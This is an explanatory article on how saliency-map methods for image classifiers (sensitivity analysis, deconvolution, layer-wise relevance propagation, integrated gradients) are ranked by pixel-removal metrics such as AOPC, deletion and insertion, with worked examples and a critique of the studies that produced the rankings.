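# Evaluating saliency maps by removing pixels: how explanation methods are ranked, and why the ranking depends on the metric

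## How saliency maps are computed and how pixel removal scores them

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each category it has learned, such as "goldfish" or "scooter". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and passes the result on. Training on labelled images sets the weights. There are usually millions of them, and nobody can tell by looking at them why a particular photograph received its label.

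A saliency map offers an explanation for a single image. It is an array with one number per pixel, which represents the pixel's importance to one chosen output of the network, usually the score of the predicted class. It is also commonly called a heatmap because it resembles a thermal photograph when drawn in colour. In their tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) argue that such explanations are useful in practice because a network can reach high accuracy by exploiting artefacts in its data, which accuracy figures alone will not reveal.

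The many methods for computing saliency maps can produce quite different maps for the same image and network. Since 2015 researchers have often compared these maps by removing pixels. They obscure the pixels that a map ranks highest, run the network again, and score the map higher the more steeply the network's output falls.

### Why there is usually no correct map to compare with

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, decided against the simpler method of comparing each map with the outline or bounding box of the object in a photograph. Their experiments with handwritten digits show why. A 4 with an open top differs from a 9 mainly in the gap where the 9 has its closing stroke, so the blank pixels in that gap are strong evidence for "4". A map that scores only the ink would match the outline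 of the digit perfectly but would still be wrong about which pixels the network relies on.

Context causes the same problem in photographs. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the network relies partly on the road, a map that highlights the road is correct, but it scores lower when compared with the car's bounding box. In both cases, faithfulness matters, meaning how well a map reflects what the network used rather than what looks right to a person.

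Inspecting the network does not settle which pixels are important either, because "importance" has more than one sensible meaning even when every weight is known. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, illustrate this with a linear classifier, whose output is the sum of each pixel value $x_p$ times a weight $w_p$. One can score a pixel by the size of its weight, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a change in that pixel, or by the product $x_p w_p$, which measures how much the pixel adds to the output. A pixel with a large weight and the value zero gets a high score on the first definition and zero on the second. Montavon and colleagues describe the first as explaining what would make an image more or less of a car, and the second as explaining what makes it a car.

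Requiring the scores to add up to the output does not rule out bad maps. For example, Bach and colleagues describe a method that divides the output among the pixels in proportion to the absolute size of each pixel's term. The scores have the correct total, but they all have the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count against a positive prediction. Bach's group therefore defines its own method by a set of constraints, and acknowledges that different maps can satisfy them. Researchers can sometimes build artificial data in which they know the relevant pixels beforehand, but they do not know them for an ordinary network and photograph.

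### From the output back to the pixels

Sensitivity analysis, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all run a forward pass on the image, then send a signal from the chosen output back to the pixels, layer by layer. They differ in how they transform the signal along the way.

In a filter layer, neuron $j$ multiplies the activation $a_i$ of each neuron $i$ in a small patch of the layer below by a weight $w_{ij}$, then adds up these contributions $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ and a constant bias $b_j$. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative sums to zero. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

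In sensitivity analysis the backward signal is the gradient: the partial derivatives of the output $f(x)$ with respect to the pixel values. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear class score, where the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel, and treat a deep network as approximately linear in the neighbourhood of the given image. The derivatives then take the place of the weights. A colour pixel $p$ has three of them, one for each channel $c$, and a norm reduces them to one score:

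$$h_p = \left\| \left( \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{p,c}} \right)_{c \in \{r,g,b\}} \right\|_q$$

Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value ($q = \infty$). Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) also try the Euclidean norm ($q = 2$) in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. Both norms discard the sign, so the score no longer shows whether raising the pixel's value would raise or lower the output.

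Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to see which input patterns activate a given part of the network. Simonyan and colleagues showed that its backward pass matches the gradient computation except at the ReLU. Let $R$ be the signal that arrives at a ReLU from above, and let $z$ be the ReLU's input in the forward pass. The gradient rule passes down $R$ if $z$ was positive and 0 otherwise. The deconvolution rule ignores $z$ and passes down $\max(0, R)$.

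This change discards negative evidence at the ReLUs. Because the filters act on the signal in the same way for every image, the image affects the map only through the positions that the pooling layers recorded and the output from which the backward pass begins. Samek, Binder and colleagues showed that, for a digit classifier without pooling layers, the deconvolution maps therefore failed to follow the shape of the individual digit.

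LRP divides up the output itself. The output neuron starts with relevance $f(x)$, and each neuron $j$ hands its relevance $R_j$ down to the neurons that feed it, in such a way that the total stays the same from layer to layer. The pixel scores then add up to $f(x)$. Bach and colleagues proposed two rules for the division. The epsilon rule follows the contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\right)}\, R_j$$

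The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the fraction finite when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. It has a price, since some relevance leaks away at every neuron, and more of it the larger $\epsilon$ is. Biases absorb some relevance as well. The alpha-beta rule avoids the unstable fraction by treating positive contributions ($z^+$) and negative ones ($z^-$) separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} + \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

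Bach and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$. Montavon and colleagues write a minus sign in front of $\beta$, so their $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ is the same setting. They found that it works well on CaffeNet, a widely used network, but that $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, which ignores negative contributions, was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. LRP is therefore a family of rules, and a result reported for LRP is for one rule with one choice of constants.

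| Layer | Sensitivity analysis | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Passes the signal where the forward sum was positive, blocks it elsewhere | Passes positive signals, sets negative ones to zero | Passes relevance unchanged |
| Filter | Multiplies the signal by the weights (the transposed filter) | Multiplies the signal by the weights (the transposed filter) | Divides relevance according to weight times activation |
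| Max-pooling | Sends the signal to the position of the largest value | Sends the signal to the position of the largest value | Sends relevance to the position of the largest value; a later variant divides it in proportion to the activations |

Two other gradient methods recur in comparisons. Gradient×input multiplies the signed derivative by the pixel's value:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

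Montavon and colleagues derive it from a first-order Taylor expansion and show that, for ReLU networks without biases, its scores add up exactly to $f(x)$. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference image $x'$, often a black one, to the input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

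These scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the change in output between the reference image and the input.

Some methods need no access to the network's internals. RISE (Petsiuk et al.) multiplies the image by thousands of random masks that darken parts of it, and records the class probability for each masked copy. A pixel's score is roughly the average probability over the masks that left it visible. Because RISE makes its map by hiding parts of the image, a good result on a pixel-removal test is less surprising for RISE than for a gradient-based method.

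### One neuron by hand

For example, suppose a neuron with no bias or ReLU has weights (3, 1, −2), and its input is a three-pixel image with values (1, 4, 1). Each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight, so the contributions are 3, 4 and −2, and they add up to an output of 5.

| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
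| LRP, epsilon rule, $\epsilon$ near zero | 3 | 4 | −2 | 2, 1, 3 |
| LRP, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ | 4.29 | 5.71 | −5 | 2, 1, 3 |

The sensitivity scores are the absolute values of the weights. Under the epsilon rule, the pixels receive 3/5, 4/5 and −2/5 of the total relevance of 5. Under the alpha-beta rule, the positive contributions add up to 7, so pixel 1 receives 2 × 3/7 × 5, about 4.29, and pixel 2 receives 2 × 4/7 × 5, about 5.71. Pixel 3 has the only negative contribution, so it receives the whole negative share, −1 × 5 = −5. The three scores again total 5.

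Gradient×input gives (3, 4, −2) here, and so does integrated gradients with an all-zero reference. Methods that give different scores on a deep network can give the same scores on a linear one. Deconvolution multiplies the output, 5, by the weights, giving magnitudes of 15, 5 and 10, which is the same ranking as sensitivity analysis. A large constant in the epsilon rule, say $\epsilon = 100$, shrinks the LRP scores to about 0.14, 0.19 and −0.10. This leaves less than a twentieth of the relevance but does not change the ranking. In a deep network the ranking can change, because neurons with small sums lose a greater proportion of their relevance than neurons with large ones.

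LRP ranks pixel 2 first and sensitivity analysis ranks it last, but both maps are computed correctly. Raising each pixel by 0.1 in turn changes the output by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, in line with the sensitivity scores. Setting only pixel 1 to zero lowers the output by 3, setting only pixel 2 to zero lowers it by 4, and setting only pixel 3 to zero raises it by 2, in line with the LRP scores.

### Removing pixels in order

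The removal test goes back to the same 2015 paper by Bach and colleagues. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, and scaled the images so that white pixels had the value −1 and black pixels the value 1. Multiplying a pixel by −1 then swaps black and white, which they called flipping. This worked for digits because nearly all their pixels are close to black or white. They warned that the method would need more thought for photographs, because a grey box hides a flower well but hardly hides a grey road or the fur of a koala.

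Their network classified 99.2 per cent of the digits correctly. When they flipped the pixels with the highest LRP scores first, its score for the true class fell quickly, and threes turned into eights. The score fell much more slowly when they started with the pixels with scores closest to zero. They also tested negative scores by computing the map of a 3 for the class "8" and flipping the pixels that counted most strongly against an 8. After a certain share of flips, the network classified the threes as eights. When they tried to turn fours into nines the same way, the score for "9" rose only moderately.

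These results support the claim that the scores contain information about the network, but they do not yet show how LRP ranks against other kinds of map. Bach and colleagues conceded that digits give their method a mild advantage, and they offered pixel flipping as "a starting point".

Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the procedure from black-and-white pixels to regions of colour photographs. In its general form it runs as follows:

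1. Compute the map for the intact image and rank the pixels, or small regions, from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Record the network's output for the intact image.
3. Overwrite the region at the top of the ranking with a replacement value, such as black, grey or random noise, and record the output again.
4. Move down the ranking, leaving the earlier replacements in place, until $L$ regions have gone.
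5. Plot the recorded outputs against the number of regions removed. The result is the removal curve.

The network's weights stay the same throughout. To turn the curve into a number, Samek, Binder and colleagues defined the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in output over all steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

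Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, and the angle brackets denote the average over all test images. A high AOPC means that the network's output falls steeply during the early removals. AOPC has the units of the network's output and depends on $L$, so values from different networks or different numbers of steps are not comparable. The first large application of AOPC compared three kinds of map on three collections of photographs, and LRP scored higher than deconvolution and sensitivity analysis.

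For the single neuron, suppose each removed pixel is set to zero. Removing pixels in the LRP order (2, 1, 3) takes the output from 5 to 1, −2 and then 0. The drops from the intact image's output are 0, 4, 7 and 5, and their mean is the AOPC, 4. The sensitivity order (1, 3, 2) gives outputs of 5, 2, 4 and 0, drops of 0, 3, 1 and 5, and an AOPC of 2.25. The output rises from 2 to 4 when pixel 3 is removed because that pixel had been lowering it.

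Comparisons include a random ordering to show what score one could get without a saliency map. Three pixels can be removed in six different orders, and the average AOPC across them is 2.5. The sensitivity ranking scores 2.25, slightly worse than chance.

The LRP ranking scores 4, the best of the six. This is guaranteed for a linear neuron, because setting a pixel to zero removes exactly its contribution, so removing the pixels with the largest contributions first always makes the output fall fastest. The example is therefore not evidence that LRP explains deep networks better. In a deep network, the effect of removing a region depends on which regions have already been removed. Even for one neuron, replacing pixels with a value other than zero can change the result.

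The choice of constants in LRP also complicates comparisons. Montavon and colleagues advise users whose LRP maps look unsatisfactory to try other propagation rules and use pixel flipping to select the best. This is reasonable for someone who wants a good map, but a rule selected this way has an advantage in any later comparison by pixel flipping, unless the competing methods were tuned the same way.

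### The reverse order, and deletion and insertion

Removing pixels from the top of the ranking is called "most relevant first" (MoRF), and removing them from the bottom is called "least relevant first" (LeRF). Some papers call these MIF and LIF. Under LeRF, a good map should make the output fall slowly, since the first pixels removed should not matter. For the neuron, reversing the LRP ranking gives the outputs 5, 7, 4 and 0, and reversing the sensitivity ranking gives 5, 1, 3 and 0. LRP again does better, but MoRF and LeRF need not agree in general, because with a small $L$ MoRF tests only the top of the ranking and LeRF only the bottom.

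Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the pair of scores now common under the names deletion and insertion. Let $x_{\mathrm{del}}(u)$ be the image after removal of the top-ranked fraction $u$ of its pixels, and $x_{\mathrm{ins}}(u)$ an empty image to which one has added the top-ranked fraction $u$. The two scores are the areas under the curves:

$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 f\big(x_{\mathrm{del}}(u)\big)\, du, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 f\big(x_{\mathrm{ins}}(u)\big)\, du$$

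In practice, a finite sum replaces the integral. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Here $f$ is the predicted probability of the class, but other outputs can be used. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) applies both scores to object detectors, and replaces the probability with a measure of similarity between the original detection and the network's output for the altered image. The choice of output matters because a class probability can fall merely because another class's score rises. For a related reason, Simonyan and colleagues generated images that maximise a class's score rather than its probability.

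Deletion is closely related to AOPC. The average output over the removal steps equals the output for the intact image minus the AOPC. For the neuron, this average is 5 − 4 = 1 under the LRP ranking and 5 − 2.25 = 2.75 under the sensitivity ranking. If two studies use the same output, steps and replacement value, and remove every pixel, the two scores will rank maps the same way. In practice, studies usually differ in these settings. Samek, Binder and colleagues stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7 per cent of the image, whereas a deletion curve normally runs until every pixel is removed.

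The insertion curve is the LeRF curve in reverse order. Removing the least relevant pixels from an image gives the same result as adding the most relevant ones to an empty image, so the neuron's insertion outputs under the LRP ranking are 0, 4, 7 and 5. This equivalence holds only if removed pixels take the same values as the pixels of the empty image. Petsiuk and colleagues overwrote pixels with a constant value for deletion, but started insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image, on which the added regions show fewer sharp edges.

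Deletion and insertion also reward different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion favors maps with a sharp peak, because removing a few well-chosen pixels is enough to lower the score, while insertion favors maps that spread their scores more widely and so include secondary evidence. The paper prefers deletion because its images stay close to the original, whereas insertion starts from an artificial image far from it. This is true of deletion's early steps, but its later steps end at an image as empty as the one insertion starts from. Deletion is also the metric on which the paper's new method leads, while RISE does well on insertion.

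## The case that pixel removal identifies the better explanation

Wojciech Samek, Alexander Binder, Grégoire Montavon, Sebastian Lapuschkin (formerly Sebastian Bach) and Klaus-Robert Müller, working in Berlin and Singapore, carried out the first large comparison by AOPC. They released it in 2015 and published an extended version in a journal in 2017. All five had helped to devise LRP, the method that ranked first. They also make the broader claim that pixel removal measures the quality of an explanation objectively and can therefore show which of two maps is better.

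### The network's output as the standard

Samek and colleagues argue that a map should show the pixels the classifier used to support its decision. People can't tell which pixels those are by looking at the map, but they can check it by running the network on altered copies of the image.

Object outlines leave out any context that the network relies on, and visual inspection depends on what the viewer expects to see. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), who were outside the LRP group, also make the second point in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that people tend to favour maps that match their expectations, possibly over maps that reflect the network more closely.

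On this view, a map can only be as good as the network it explains. If the training images contained no threes, the network could not have learned that the missing strokes on the left separate a 3 from an 8, and a faithful map would not mark them. A classifier with random weights should produce uninformative maps with any explanation method.

Samek and colleagues tested this idea by following a network through its training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy and the AOPC of its maps moved together, so the researchers suggested that AOPC might indicate how good a network is without labelled test images. They call this first evidence. But if a network grows more confident during training, its output can fall further when pixels are removed, so AOPC can rise even if the ranking of the pixels does not improve.

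### The experiment on three sets of photographs

The comparison used two networks that other researchers had trained, without changing either. One learned 205 scene categories from about 2.4 million pictures in the MIT Places collection. The other, the Caffe reference model, learned from 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a collection used for object recognition. Both share an architecture of five convolution layers, three fully connected layers, ReLUs, max-pooling and two local normalisation layers.

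The test used 5,040 images from each of three sets. The Places network classified images from MIT Places and from SUN397, another collection of scenes. The Caffe model classified images from ILSVRC2012, the ImageNet competition set. Each map explained the class that the network predicted, so the procedure needed no correct labels.

Samek and colleagues divided each image into non-overlapping regions of 9×9 pixels and removed the most relevant regions first. They filled each removed region with random values drawn from a uniform distribution. To limit computing time, they stopped after 100 steps, when they had overwritten 15.7 per cent of the image. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance, so testing one kind of map on one image set required about five million runs of a network. They chose 9×9 regions because 100 of them cover a substantial part of the image, and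 because they roughly match the size of the networks' filters.

For sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, they tried combining the three colour channels with the Euclidean norm and with the largest absolute value. For LRP, they used the 2015 paper's settings without tuning: the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, and the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 100$.

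### LRP first, deconvolution second, sensitivity analysis last

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three image sets, and the epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution came second and was clearly better than random ordering. Sensitivity analysis came last. It beat random ordering on MIT Places, at least in the early steps, but on SUN397 removing regions at random lowered the network's output faster. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers repeated the test with dropout active, a training technique that switches off neurons at random.

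All the maps beat random ordering by a larger margin on ILSVRC2012 than on the two scene datasets. Samek and colleagues attribute this to clutter in the scenes. When a picture shows a single object, the background matters little, so a good ranking has a large advantage over a random one. A scene has evidence almost everywhere, so random removal also removes some of it.

They added a second kind of measurement that does not involve the network. A good map, they argue, highlights the relevant regions and nothing else, so it should contain little noise and compress well. Samek and colleagues therefore saved the maps as image files and compared the average sizes, in kilobytes:

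| Image set | Format | Sensitivity analysis | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| ILSVRC2012 | PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| MIT Places | PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| SUN397 | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| ILSVRC2012 | JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| MIT Places | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

Ranking the methods by file size gives the same order as ranking them by AOPC. The LRP maps were also the least complex by entropy, which measures how irregular the pixel values are. This agreement is limited support, because a method that put a single dot in the middle of every map would produce the smallest files and explain nothing. File size can indicate that a map is noisy, but not whether the remaining pixels are the ones the network used. The researchers treat file size as an auxiliary criterion.

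The main experiment removed regions of 9×9 pixels. An appendix to the journal version tests regions of 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and 19×19 pixels, with the same order of removal and the same noise. LRP with a stabilised epsilon rule won at every size, but second and third place depended on the size: deconvolution beat sensitivity analysis at 9×9 and 19×19, and lost to it at the three smaller sizes. Samek and colleagues explain this by the networks' filters, which are up to 11 pixels wide. Deconvolution maps contain many patterns that look like whole filters. Removing a region about as large as a filter wipes out the filter's response, while removing a few pixels hardly affects it.

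In the appendix, the researchers also tuned LRP slightly. Because $\epsilon = 100$ had done much better than $\epsilon = 0.01$ in the main experiment, they dropped the lower value and added $\epsilon = 1$, which did best. The rival methods' only setting was the choice of norm, and the appendix included them only with the Euclidean norm. LRP had already won the main experiment, so the tuning cannot explain that result, but it may have widened LRP's margin in the appendix.

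### How the LRP group explains the result

Samek and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect this ranking. The most important is that sensitivity analysis shows what would make an image more or less of a scooter, rather than what makes it a scooter. In one of their examples, it gives high scores to an empty street because painting motorbike-like shapes there would raise the output for "scooter". Those scores correctly describe the effect of small changes in the right direction. But the street holds little of the existing evidence for the scooter, so covering it with noise does not lower the output much.

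This also explains why the poor result for sensitivity analysis does not conflict with research on adversarial examples, in which tiny changes computed from the gradient make a network misclassify an image. Those changes alter the whole image in one carefully chosen direction, whereas the removal test is meant to identify regions where almost any large change would disrupt the classification.

A second reason is continuity. The gradient rule at a ReLU switches the signal on or off, so a slight change in the image can move a high score from one feature to another. They say LRP gives steadier maps because it does not multiply its signal by such a switch. They also point out that LRP separates evidence for a class from evidence against it, and that its scores have a known total. Deconvolution lacks both properties, and they think its maps are noisier because a few strong signals can dominate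 them.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) partly supports the same conclusion with a separate argument. It proposes a rule for any saliency method: if two inputs differ in one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. The gradient breaks this rule wherever the output has levelled off. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel brightens and then stays flat. On the flat part the derivative is zero, even though brightening the pixel caused the rise. Deconvolution breaks the rule too. The paper says LRP addresses the problem by taking large steps instead of infinitesimal ones, but finds that LRP violates another of its requirements.

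Samek and colleagues suggest that sensitivity analysis collapsed on SUN397 because the Places network had never been trained on SUN397 images. Its derivatives there would therefore describe small variations in a part of the image space where training had not shaped the function well. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the two image sets may differ in other ways.

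### The charge that the test favours LRP

The designers of LRP also designed the test, so the two may share a hidden assumption. Samek and colleagues reply that the test assumes only that a good map ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification, and doesn't rely on LRP's conservation of relevance. They add that their set-up was slightly unfavourable to LRP, because LRP treats an output of zero as the point of greatest uncertainty, while a network trained to choose among many classes may be most uncertain at some positive value. They could have retrained the networks to suit LRP but chose not to.

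The reply is right about conservation. One can multiply all the scores in a map by ten, which ruins the total, and the ranking and the AOPC stay the same. But LRP and the removal test have something else in common, which is the idea of importance as the difference between a pixel's presence and its absence. For a network that simply adds up weighted pixel values, replacing pixel $p$ with noise of mean $\mu$ lowers the output on average by

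$$w_p\,(x_p - \mu)$$

If the noise averages zero on the network's input scale, this is exactly the pixel's LRP score. With any other average, the two differ. For the neuron with weights (3, 1, −2) and pixel values (1, 4, 1), LRP gives scores of 3, 4 and −2. If the noise averages 2, the average falls in output from removing each pixel alone are −3, 2 and 2, so removing pixel 1 now raises the output and removing pixel 3 lowers it.

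Sensitivity analysis, by contrast, predicts the effect of tiny changes, and would do best in a test that altered every pixel slightly. Samek and colleagues concede that it addresses "a slightly different problem". Ancona and colleagues also distinguish the two tasks, calling sensitivity analysis a local method and LRP a global one. They regard global methods as usually more desirable for an explanation. The removal test is fair, and sensitivity analysis deserves its low score, if one agrees that an explanation should account for the evidence present in the image. But the score is irrelevant to someone who wants to know how to change the image so that the network's answer changes.

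### Noise on purpose

Samek and colleagues knew that images with patches of uniform noise look nothing like training photographs. They wanted a region to count as relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the classifier's output. Filling the region with realistic content would require a model of images, whose assumptions could favour some regions over others, whereas uniform noise treats all regions alike. Another of their stated aims was to test how the classifier behaves on off-distribution images.

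This choice is in tension with their account of SUN397. If the network's derivatives are untrustworthy on images unlike its training data, its outputs may also be untrustworthy on images that are one-sixth noise. The best defence is that all the methods are tested with the same noise, and random ordering shows how much damage the noise does by itself. That defence works as long as the noise does similar damage wherever it is placed. Critics doubt this because a patch also adds edges and textures that can affect the network's output.

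The group's advice soon changed. A 2017 tutorial by Montavon and two colleagues, who had all worked on the AOPC comparison, gives the general rule that removing pixels should keep the altered image as close as possible to real data, so that the network keeps working reliably.

### What separates LRP from sensitivity analysis

The two methods differ in at least three ways. LRP keeps the sign of each score, takes the pixel's value into account, and uses its own rule to pass the signal back through the network. The experiment changed all three at once, so it does not show which of them produced the gap.

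Whether a map is signed could by itself greatly affect its ranking. When the most relevant regions are removed first, a signed map leaves evidence against the class until last. A sensitivity map gives a high score to any pixel with a large derivative, whatever its sign, so its top ranks can include regions whose removal raises the output. Ancona and colleagues left absolute gradients out of their comparison for this reason. But sign cannot fully explain the ranking, because the deconvolution maps were also unsigned (a norm combined their colour channels) and still beat sensitivity analysis at the main region size.

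Samek and colleagues did not include gradient×input, which would have been the natural control because it differs from LRP only in how it passes the signal back through the network. The tutorial by Montavon and colleagues has a small comparison of this kind, on a network trained on handwritten digits. They set 4×4 patches to black in order of relevance and compared sensitivity analysis, a version of LRP and a simple Taylor decomposition, which in a ReLU network without biases is gradient×input. Following LRP's order made the output fall fastest. This version of LRP gives no negative scores for a positive prediction, so its lead did not come from keeping the sign of the scores. This is some evidence that the propagation rule itself helps, but it comes from one digit network, and they present it as an illustration.

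### When epsilon-LRP equals gradient×input

Ancona and colleagues show that LRP with the epsilon rule gives exactly the same map as gradient×input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. Two earlier papers had also proved this.

The proof works down from the output. Suppose that the relevance of each neuron $j$ in some layer is its activation times a factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$. This holds at the output, where the relevance is the output itself and the factor is 1. Let $z_j$ be the neuron's full weighted sum, including its bias. If $\epsilon$ is small enough to ignore, the rule gives each neuron $i$ in the layer below

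$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j c_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{a_j}{z_j}\, c_j$$

This is again an activation times a factor, so the same argument applies at each layer down to the pixels. The factors follow the chain rule for gradients, except that the ratio $a_j / z_j$ replaces the derivative of the nonlinearity. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. The factor at each pixel is therefore the gradient, and the LRP score is the gradient times the pixel's value.

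The networks in the AOPC comparison do not fully meet the conditions:

| Condition of the proof | The networks and rules in the AOPC comparison |
|---|---|
| ReLUs are the only nonlinearities, and no units multiply activations together | ReLUs throughout, but also two local normalisation layers |
| The bias counts as part of the sum in the denominator | The printed formula leaves the bias out |
| $\epsilon$ is negligible | Roughly true of 0.01 where sums are large, but not of 100 |
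| The rule is the epsilon rule | The alpha-beta rule falls outside the proof |

Local normalisation divides a neuron's activation by a quantity that grows with the activity of its neighbours. In Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, the formula is

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + b \sum_i x_i^2\right)^c}$$

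Standard LRP has no exact rule for this. According to Montavon and colleagues, the original LRP paper ignored such layers and passed the relevance of $y_k$ on to $x_k$. Gradient×input would do the same if it treated the denominator as a constant. The true gradient has extra terms, because raising $x_k$ also changes the denominator for its neighbours. With a very small $\epsilon$ and the bias in the denominator, LRP on these networks would thus be gradient×input with two layers simplified, so the two methods would produce similar but not identical maps.

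A large $\epsilon$ moves it further away. For an active neuron the ratio becomes $z_j / (z_j + \epsilon)$, which is close to 1 for strongly active neurons and close to 0 for weakly active ones. A small network from the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues shows the effect. It computes the larger of two positive inputs from three ReLU neurons, which receive $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$, by adding half of each. Working through the epsilon rule by hand gives these scores for two almost identical inputs:

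| Input | Gradient×input, and LRP with $\epsilon$ near zero | LRP with $\epsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2.01, 2) | 2.01 and 0 | 0.54 and 0.53 |
| (2, 2.01) | 0 and 2.01 | 0.53 and 0.54 |

With $\epsilon$ near zero, a tiny change in the input moves the entire score from one feature to the other, because a neuron whose sum is only 0.01 still passes on a full-strength signal. Setting $\epsilon$ to 1 cuts the signal through that neuron about a hundredfold and makes the scores steady, but they then add up to about 1.07 instead of 2.01.

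Two of the theoretical advantages claimed for LRP therefore do not hold for every LRP rule. On a ReLU network, the epsilon rule with a negligible $\epsilon$ is as discontinuous as gradient×input. It also gives a score of zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it has the same problem with flat outputs that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* finds in the gradient.

The removal results partly fit this picture. In the AOPC comparison, $\epsilon = 100$ did much better than $\epsilon = 0.01$, the setting closest to gradient×input, which suggests that damping the weak neurons contributed to LRP's success. But Binder and colleagues found that the benefit depends on how LRP handles the normalisation layers. They removed the most relevant pixels first from 5,000 images each of ImageNet and MIT Places, and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better. When they ignored the normalisation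 layers, $\epsilon = 100$ scored 2.75 points lower than $\epsilon = 0.01$ on ImageNet and 12.91 lower on MIT Places. When they handled those layers with a first-order Taylor approximation, $\epsilon = 0.01$ scored lower instead, by 41.75 and 22.55 points. Under both treatments, $\epsilon = 1$ was best.

In the same experiment, different rules that all go by the name "LRP" scored very differently. With the normalisation layers ignored, $\epsilon = 1$ beat the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ by 42.61 points on ImageNet, and that rule beat the version with $\alpha = 1$ by 49.07. The version with $\alpha = 1$ came last on both image sets, yet Montavon and colleagues, from the same group, later recommended it as the default for hidden layers because it behaves stably and has a clear theoretical basis.

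### What the sensitivity-n test found

Ancona and colleagues also proposed a removal test of their own, which uses the size of the scores and not just their order. A map satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores add up to the fall in output when one sets those features to zero:

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = f(x) - f(x_{S \to 0})$$

They prove that none of the methods they study can satisfy this for every $n$ unless the network behaves linearly. The function that returns the larger of two inputs shows why. At (2, 2), removing either input alone changes nothing, so for $n = 1$ both scores must be zero. Removing both lowers the output by 2, so for $n = 2$ the scores must add up to 2. A single number per feature cannot express that each input can replace the other.

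Since perfect agreement is impossible, the researchers measured how closely the two sides of the equation correlate. For each value of $n$, from one feature to about 80 per cent of them, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features per input and averaged the correlation over about a thousand inputs from each data set. They compared gradient×input, integrated gradients, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT (a related method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input) and Occlusion-1, which scores each feature by setting only that feature to zero. The networks included several digit classifiers, a small CIFAR-10 network, the large Inception V3 photograph classifier and two classifiers of film reviews.

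Epsilon-LRP and gradient×input scored the same wherever all the nonlinearities were ReLUs, as the proof predicts. With sigmoid or softplus, epsilon-LRP did not produce meaningful maps. Both functions are nonzero at zero, so the ratio $a_j / z_j$ can become very large when the sum $z_j$ is small, and a few features then take nearly all the relevance. This limits the claim by Samek and colleagues that LRP suits general network architectures, at least for the basic epsilon rule.

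Occlusion-1 did best for very small sets of features, as it must at $n = 1$, and its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP were better at capturing the joint effect of many features. A removal curve on one digit classifier showed the same trade-off. Removing pixels in the Occlusion-1 order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels integrated gradients had the greater effect. The method that ranks first could therefore depend on whether the comparison stops at 10 pixels or continues to 100.

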